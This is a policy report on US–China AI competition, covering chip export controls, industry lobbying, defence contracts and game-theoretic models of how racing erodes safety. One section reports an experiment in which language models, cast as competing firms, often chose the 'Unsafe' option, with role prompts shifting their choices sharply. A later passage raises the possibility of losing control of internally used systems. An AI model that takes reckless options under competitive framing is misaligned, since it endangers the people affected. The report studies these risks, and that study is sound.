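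By 2 June Trump had signed a version that asks for up to 30 days for review, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). This cut the maximum review period by two-thirds. Commercial interests may have mattered as much as competition with China. *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had pushed against the draft, and mentions industry fears that slower releases would reduce profits. The order survived because officials were worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the world's software. Fear of losing to China seems to have delayed and weakened the review without preventing it.

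Technology companies cited competition with China to oppose regulation well before the debate over chatbots. When Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Transformer's account of this lobbying, based on research its author did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others for the paper *When the Chips Are Down*, includes more recent examples. In 2025, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements warning that the United States could lose its lead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies it believes would help China gain AI superiority.

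Companies also cite China to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which uses chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls because it fears that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily. Each position fits the company's commercial interests. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the larger benefit to the industry comes from the merging of economic and security goals, which brings companies support from their own government and possibly many others.

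### Defence contracts

Rivalry has also increased funding for military AI. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period, two contractors that had warned about China won large contracts. Palantir, which makes software for armed forces and intelligence agencies, secured deals worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, received a $249 million contract in 2022. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

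Chinese military spending gives the Pentagon a real reason to buy AI, though contractors also have reason to exaggerate that spending. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, regards the growth of "dual-use" AI, which has both civilian and military uses, as one of four trends that could reshape the competition. It expects more countries to want their own AI, which may lead to several centres of AI around the world and more restrictions on AI trade for security reasons.

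Developers of general-purpose models have also become defence contractors. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 the department and Anthropic clashed over who decides how the armed forces may use Claude. Anthropic insisted that the model not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

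When Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department, which Sam Altman said contained similar limits. The dispute was mainly about control, and neither of Anthropic's limits specifically concerned China. But Hegseth had already told the department to put speed before caution, and a competitor was ready to take the work. A company in that position can still refuse a use it considers dangerous, but it may lose the customer without preventing the use.

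### China's choices

The rivalry is an explicit reason for the Chinese government's heavy investment in domestic chips. According to Williams (2025), Xi Jinping wants China to be self-sufficient so that it can withstand American restrictions, and cities and companies are working out how to carry out his orders. Chan told Congress that China is trying to localise nearly every major part of the semiconductor supply chain. China would have economic reasons to do this even without American controls, since chips are a huge market and foreign companies take most of the profit.

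The policy has also changed Chinese companies' products. Zhang (2026) presents DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, as part of Beijing's effort to build a self-sufficient system of models, software and domestic chips. A few days later, China's main economic planning body blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, but its engineers wrote the early code in Beijing and Wuhan. Beijing now restricts which technology first developed in China American companies can acquire, in addition to Washington's restrictions on the chips that reach Chinese developers.

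Rivalry is a weaker explanation for China's AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The initiative resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015, and its most urgent aims are to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. China's planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. China would want these benefits even if the United States had no AI industry. But the shortage of advanced chips makes the policy more attractive, because a factory can use a cheap, year-old model.

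The release of open-weight models probably has several causes too. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, chip restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less computing power. Publishing a model also lets foreign users run it on their own hardware, so the developer can gain users without using its scarce chips to serve them. But ordinary business strategy explains much of this. A company that is behind can attract attention by giving away what the leader sells. Alibaba, as noted earlier, still keeps some of its models closed.

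China has kept regulating AI despite the rivalry. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow government rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. These rules serve censorship and political control as well as consumer protection, so they are poor evidence that the Chinese government is cautious about dangerous capabilities. But Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier while seeking approvals that no American developer needs, which weakens the American argument that any regulation would let China take the lead.

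### Europe's postponement

The European Union also changed its rules. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

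The European Commission cited competitiveness when it proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a programme to simplify rules and cut costs for European companies. The programme followed a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, on how far Europe had fallen behind the United States and China. The Commission also pointed out that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards setting out how companies should comply. This would have made a delay hard to avoid even without foreign competitors, though concern about competitiveness probably made it easier to agree on. The same law also tightened some rules, with new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

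### Whether the controls slowed China

The best evidence that export controls slowed China is the gap in chip production. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that in 2026 America will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. That would make the American total between 43 and 111 times as large. Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described the shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint. Chris McGuire, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, emphasises that TSMC can no longer make AI chips for Chinese designers, who therefore depend on Chinese factories.

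These figures don't show how much of the gap the controls caused. Huawei was behind Nvidia before 2022, and Chinese developers would have had less capital than American ones anyway. But without the controls, China could have bought Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's, and its companies wanted them. According to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, the US Justice Department has brought a $2.5 billion smuggling case, which would be the largest export control violation in American history. Smuggling on that scale shows that the controls can be evaded, but it is also evidence that legal supplies fall well short of demand.

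Critics of chip export controls point to the models that Chinese companies have built despite them. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) examined recent Chinese releases, including Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, and found that major companies were still obtaining restricted chips. It also found that Chinese laboratories could use better software to train leading models on weaker, unrestricted chips such as the H20. The paper concluded that hardware controls were futile. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls may just as easily have encouraged innovation in China as held it back.

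Impressively efficient Chinese models don't prove that chips matter little. Models trained on the H20, an American chip, show that the limits at the time were loose. American developers can also apply the efficient methods that Chinese developers publish, and can do so on many times as many chips. The critics have a stronger case when they question how useful the controls are against military AI, which was their original target. Gupta and Reddie note that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise the radar and missile components of American and allied destroyers. No plausible limit on data-centre chips would stop such systems.

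The controls probably did intensify China's effort to become self-sufficient, because they guaranteed domestic chipmakers a market once Chinese AI companies could no longer choose the better foreign product. But the production estimates suggest that domestic chips have not yet replaced those the controls cut off. Losing Nvidia's chips hurts China immediately, whereas a domestic industry takes many years to build and could eventually leave Washington with much less influence. Sacks's argument for selling chips depends on that later loss of influence, while the argument for withholding them depends on the next few years being unusually important. Some supporters of withholding them add that the delay would allow more time for safety work.

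Most estimates put Chinese models only four to nine months behind American ones, which is surprising if American chip production is at least 43 times Huawei's. Efficient methods, published research, distillation, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad could explain the small gap. The November rule targets chips rented abroad. If these have been important, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027, and Zhipu's reported postponements may be an early sign of this. The result will be hard to interpret, though, because American developers are also trying to block distillation, which could widen the gap too.

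## The argument that competition leads to unsafe deployment

The claim that competition makes AI developers careless depends on four assumptions:

1. Safety work costs speed.
2. Being first pays much more than being second.
3. Each competitor expects the others not to hold back.
4. Part of the harm from an accident falls on others.

The earlier example of the leaky email assistant fits all four assumptions, because the repair took time, a rival was about to launch and might have won the customers, and the bank statements belonged to other people. If all four hold, a company will take more risk than it would without rivals, and all the competitors may end up worse off than if they had all been careful. But the assumptions don't determine how much more risk the company will take, and each is open to an objection.

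### Safety work costs speed

Testing takes time, researchers and chips that a company could otherwise use to build its next model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "alignment tax". Bengio and colleagues note that a developer may lose market share if it delays a release for more testing, and that countries face a similar choice.

One objection to this argument is that unsafe products lose customers. A law firm won't buy an assistant that leaks its files, so a company that sells to law firms has to fix leaks. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) expects government and business customers to be especially averse to risk, but warns that consumers may know little about a product's dangers and that some of those dangers fall on people other than the buyer. If a company uses a model only internally, for example to speed up its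 own research, it has no customers to lose. Customers also care mainly about harm to themselves. A bank wants a chatbot that doesn't invent interest rates, but it gains little from a safeguard that stops strangers from planning cyberattacks with the same model. The argument is therefore weak for ordinary reliability and much stronger for protection against misuse.

Safety work might also take too little time to matter. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the United States can do this work and still keep its lead over China. Chinese models are several months behind, so a month of extra testing would be very unlikely to give China the lead, but it could easily give another American company the lead.

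### Being first pays much more than being second

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI would last, which is an objection to this assumption. *Against Racing to AGI* adds that international cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of racing at much smaller risk, and that racing is therefore in nobody's self-interest.

However, a government can race by mistake, and a company may hurry in order to survive, even when coming first wouldn't bring a lasting advantage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI startups are under pressure to survive as well as to dominate their market, and that this makes them even less careful about rare, extreme dangers. Suppose a startup has a 40% chance of going bankrupt if it develops its product slowly. If it hurries, the chance falls to 10%, but there is also a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that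 would ruin it. Hurrying cuts its total risk of ruin from 40% to about 11%. The catastrophe might be thousands of times worse for the public than a bankruptcy, but the startup would lose everything it has in either case.

### Each competitor expects the others not to hold back

A developer has less reason to wait if it thinks its rivals will go ahead anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes an acute fear of being overtaken in the race between the United States and China, and cites the closure of safety teams at major AI laboratories as evidence that competitors are minimising the alignment tax. The closures are weak evidence for this, because a company can also close a team over internal quarrels or a change of strategy. Even if competition did cause them, it may not have been competition with China, since the closest rivals of the leading American laboratories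 are other American laboratories.

People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of disaster. The earlier example of two countries showed why those estimates matter and how two careful competitors could start racing just because they misjudged each other.

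Developers can easily misjudge each other because they can't see inside each other's laboratories. Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes it harder for competitors to cooperate on safety research, which might otherwise give them some reason to trust each other. They also point out that the developers most willing to ignore safety may be the first to reach superintelligence. A single reckless competitor could then endanger everyone, even if most others were careful.

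### Part of the harm from an accident falls on others

If an AI system helps criminals shut down a hospital, the patients suffer more than the developer, but developers also have something to lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) remarked that developers want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island". The 1979 accident at that American nuclear plant hurt the whole industry, including uninvolved companies.

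A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, the victims or taxpayers bear at least nine-tenths of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. Insurers don't have to choose between spending on safety and spending on the next model, so they could insist on minimum precautions. Few developers would need an insurance requirement if their own losses already made them careful enough.

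This fourth assumption would be a concern even without competition, since a monopolist whose accidents mostly hurt other people would also take too many risks. The other three are reasons why rivals might make the problem worse.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the argument into a simple mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

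A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. Abandoning safety adds at most one point to a team's score in the race, which will rarely change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10 (μ = 10) but often will if they range from 0 to 1 (μ = 1).

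If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams are in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they therefore all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. In an equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes who wins only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. The chance that the team's capability falls in that range is ε/μ, whatever the best rival's capability is. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore εse/μ.

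The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

Safety can't exceed 1, so if μ is at least ne, every team chooses s = 1 and there is no disaster. Otherwise the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(ne). Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. With μ = e = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and the risk is 50%, while five teams choose s = 1/5 and the risk is 80%.

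If two teams both choose complete safety, each has an expected result of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its expected result rises to about 0.54, so the other team has a reason to do the same. The cuts stop at s = 0.5, because a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected result from 0.25 to about 0.24. By then, each team's expected result is half what it would have been with complete safety. Five teams do even worse, with an expected result of 0.04 each, compared with 0.2 if they had all been completely safe.

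In these examples e = 1, so a losing team is no worse off after a disaster than after a rival's success. The first three assumptions are therefore enough to produce the high risks, even without harm to others.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these disaster risks for μ = 1:

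| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When everyone knows all the capabilities, the most capable team wins, but it must keep its safety level low enough that the second team doesn't gain by overtaking it. If the leader's safety level is s and the gap in capability is Δ, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level slightly below s − Δ, which is also the expected value it gets from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets an expected value of s(1 − e). The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. With e = 1,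 a leader with a gap of 0.05 takes a 95% risk of disaster. For two teams with μ = 1, the average gap is one third, which gives an average safety level of one third and a 67% risk. A team that doesn't know whether the race is close can't respond to a narrow gap in this way.

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows that it can win only by taking more risk. With two teams and μ = e = 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The strongest possible team chooses 0.5 and all weaker teams choose less, whereas every team chooses 0.5 when no team knows any capability, including its own.

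Ignorance is the safest condition throughout, but that doesn't make secrecy a good policy. Teams usually have some idea of their own strength, and the bottom two rows show that at lower enmity it can be safer for them to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent the trust teams would need for an agreement.

Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk in this model. For two teams without any information, halving it eliminates the risk. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk by making a weak and reckless winner less likely. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

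The 50% and 80% figures are not forecasts, because they assume that teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. That is hard to believe of two American companies if the disaster could kill their own staff. The model also has only one round, so nobody can learn, retaliate or build a reputation. Teams all have the same enmity and can't make agreements, and no government can punish them. Safety never improves a product, the highest score always wins, and only the winner's safety matters. But the model shows that competitors who fully understand the danger can still produce a high risk of disaster.

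### What later models add

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to the model for the case of two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)). The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 98% of the time if m = 20. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases a state's chance of winning.

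Luck also changes the result about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities increases the risk, compared with private knowledge, only when the race is very decisive, and otherwise reduces it. They expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, which describes most new AI models fairly well. An AGI that required an unknown breakthrough would be closer to the other extreme.

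Their historical example is the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller worried that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to allow time for more calculations. The government didn't know how far Germany had got, which gave it a reason to hurry. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. In this case, more information about the rival might well have reduced the risk.

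Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. The more the loser's precautions affect the danger, the riskier the race becomes, because each state relies partly on the other's caution and takes fewer precautions itself.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) studies when a state that is behind will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a wider gap between the rivals increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. A state that is losing may take the risk if its rival is a bitter enemy, but accept second place if the rival is tolerable. Whether a large American lead would calm or alarm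 China therefore depends partly on what Chinese leaders think the United States would do with it.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how a rise in the price of computing power affects competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance. If the competitors are all alike, a higher price makes them safer if and only if extra resources increase performance faster than they increase safety, because the higher price then holds back performance more than safety. If safety research itself needs huge amounts of computing power, a higher price can make them less safe.

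A large enough subsidy to one competitor can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small. Subsidising a competitor that is much more concerned about safety than the others also usually reduces the risk, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more concerned often increases it. A likely reason is that the money makes the race closer without making the recipient cautious enough to compensate. A government that wanted to support the most responsible AI company would therefore need to know how much more responsible it was, which companies have an incentive to exaggerate.

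Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine what happens when more companies share the same total resources. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the industry into more companies shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. This happens because a company with rivals has an extra reason to hurry: it could reach AGI before they do, as well as sooner than it otherwise would.

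In the model, companies race once the market passes a critical size, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This can be rational for each company because the danger remains if it stops while the others continue. Giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can all help under some conditions. Mergers would also concentrate power over AI in fewer hands, which is a serious drawback even if they reduce the risk of an accident.

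*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes underinvestment in safety caused by competition as a familiar mechanism in this literature. But in models where a disaster can strike all competitors at any time during the race, rivals can also have a reason to slow down.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and told them that each represented a company competing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 people and the 2,888 decisions they made after the first round.

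In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

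Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these expected earnings for players who never change their choice:

| A player's expected points | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always Unsafe, opponent always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player always Safe, opponent always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

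When the maximum risk is 10%, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so players have little reason for restraint. When it is 60% or 90%, a player does better by matching an opponent who always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. These were the study's two main registered predictions, and neither was supported. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

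The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. A player could win by choosing Unsafe just once, and a higher maximum hardly lowers the expected score from doing so. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice gives an expected 103 points at a maximum risk of 60% and 99 at 90%, compared with 59 for a tie.

The group with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing how the others had behaved. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. When the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

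The best-known results come from exploratory analyses, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the full statistical models, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for a player in an average position who had just chosen Safe. This result is fairly robust, although it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had originally registered.

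The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this association was barely significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated association was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

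Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. They say it reproduces the differences between the groups, but its best fit assumes a lot of random behaviour and only weak copying of success. With stronger copying, the model predicts Unsafe choices about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time in the three groups, which is far from what people did.

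The experiment can't show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival and the same prize. Testing that would require a comparison group who played alone or for a smaller prize. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt millions of people who had no say. The participants were strangers playing for a few pounds over twenty minutes, with no board, regulator, safety staff or army. The results make it plausible that one competitor's recklessness encourages another's, but they don't show how strong this effect would be in an AI laboratory or a government.

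### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) repeated the race with language models as players. Both researchers from the original experiment took part in the new study. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Humans chose it 56% of the time. People varied widely in how they played, while most models played in only a few ways.

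The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven they compared with humans. It was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% when updating the state of the race and 17% when working out expected payoffs. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Swapping the letters' meanings changed how the model responded to different background stories, although the game was the same.

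Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is an imperfect test of the prediction that more competitors mean more danger. Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model that it represented a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are better evidence of how prompts affect models than of how competition does, and they cannot replace evidence about people.

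### What experts expect

In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study in which 272 AI experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds. The experts could see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and revise their own. They rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, and higher than the other 21 risks. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk.

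A catastrophe in this survey meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A major software failure could cause losses that large without killing anybody, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance of human extinction. The lower figure is also hard to interpret, because each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be.

The survey can't settle whether competition leads to unsafe deployment either, because it defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe and error-prone systems. The experts estimated how much harm such a race would do. An expert who thought competition had no effect on safety, or improved it, could express this only by giving a low rating.

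## When a shared danger makes rivals slow down

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once and can't react to one another. Real developers repeatedly decide how fast to go, with some idea of what their rivals are doing. This can give them a reason to slow down if they face a shared hazard, a danger that one competitor's system creates for all of them.

Suppose two mining companies are tunnelling towards the same gold under a lake. If either breaks through the lake bed, both mines flood. Each company wants to reach the gold first, but digging faster than its engineers can prop up the roof endangers its own mine as well as its rival's. Each therefore has a reason to slow down even without an inspector. But if the other company digs recklessly anyway, slowing down may not help, because a breach in the other tunnel would still flood both mines.

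At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said "I think so." At the same forum, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard. In September they followed it with a simpler and more hopeful model.

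### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that care only about their own profits. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold also rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate λ measures how likely this is. At λ = 0.1 a year, the chance of a disaster within a year is just under 10%.

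A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's capability does. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, meaning they advance only as fast as safety does, at a fraction g of full speed, their profits grow at g(α − β), but there is no danger.

A stream of profits that starts at 1 a year, grows at rate x, faces a hazard λ and loses value to impatience at rate r is worth 1/(r − x + λ). If the hazard is constant above the threshold and both firms start exactly at it, this gives:

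- 1/(r − α + β + λ) if both race forever
- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever

The table below uses r = 0.25, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5. Its values are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, and the last column shows which pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium.

| Hazard rate λ | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.7 | Only racing |
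| 0.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

Racing and pacing are worth the same when the hazard λ is 0.1. In general, the two are equal when λ = (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth that the two firms give up by pacing together. Below that hazard, either firm would break a pacing arrangement, because it can always get at least the value of racing.

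### Why both can prefer restraint and still race

At any hazard above 0.1, such as λ = 0.2, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but neither can choose for both. If the firms are level and one expects the other to race whatever happens, slowing down alone won't keep the frontier below the threshold. The slower firm would face the same danger with lower profits, so it races too, and its rival can reason the same way.

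A firm with a lead has a little more control over the danger, because its rival can't create any until it catches up. If the leader slows down to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard λ for a while. When λ is greater than (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example, the leader is better off slowing down even if its rival never does, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Below that level, the leader prefers to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, which uses different numbers, a leader who slows down until its rival catches up ends up about 1.5% worse off than one who races from the start.

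The two cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so the range in which firms can get stuck in a race is wider when each firm's progress hurts the other more. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, joint growth would be the same, but the upper cutoff would fall to 0.15, and pacing would be the only remaining outcome at a hazard of 0.2.

Pacing also requires the leading company to give up its lead, which it may find hard to accept. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed. Once the leader decides to accommodate its rival, it slows down or pauses until the rival catches up, and then the two move together.

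The firms may also have passed the safety threshold already. They would then have to pause while safety catches up, and the systems they had already built would still endanger them during the pause. With a hazard of 0.2 in the example, two level firms do better by pausing only if safety can catch up within about two years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, even though the danger is the same. Faster safety research shortens the wait and also lowers both cutoffs, which fall by half if g rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

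The model makes restraint look easier by assuming that both firms know the hazard, the speed of safety research and the exact point at which AI becomes dangerous. No real developer knows any of these. But the model also assumes that the firms ignore harm to anyone else, and firms that cared about the public as well would find pacing easier to sustain.

### Secrecy and distrust

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. But AI companies often have more capable models in-house than they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh also examine the case where a model becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create danger, only after a fixed lag. Each firm then paces as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and races forever once it discovers that the rival has cheated. By then the cheating firm has a lead that the other can't close even at full speed.

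Rivals can sustain a slower pace despite more secrecy when the danger is greater. For the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag in detecting a rival's progress of almost six years at a hazard of 0.2, but only about eleven months at 0.12. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside body such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, track their internal progress, because this would shorten the lag. Their assumption that unreleased models are harmless is doubtful, since a company can lose control of a system it uses only internally. A company that cheated would then face the danger sooner, and so would a rival that didn't know about the cheating.

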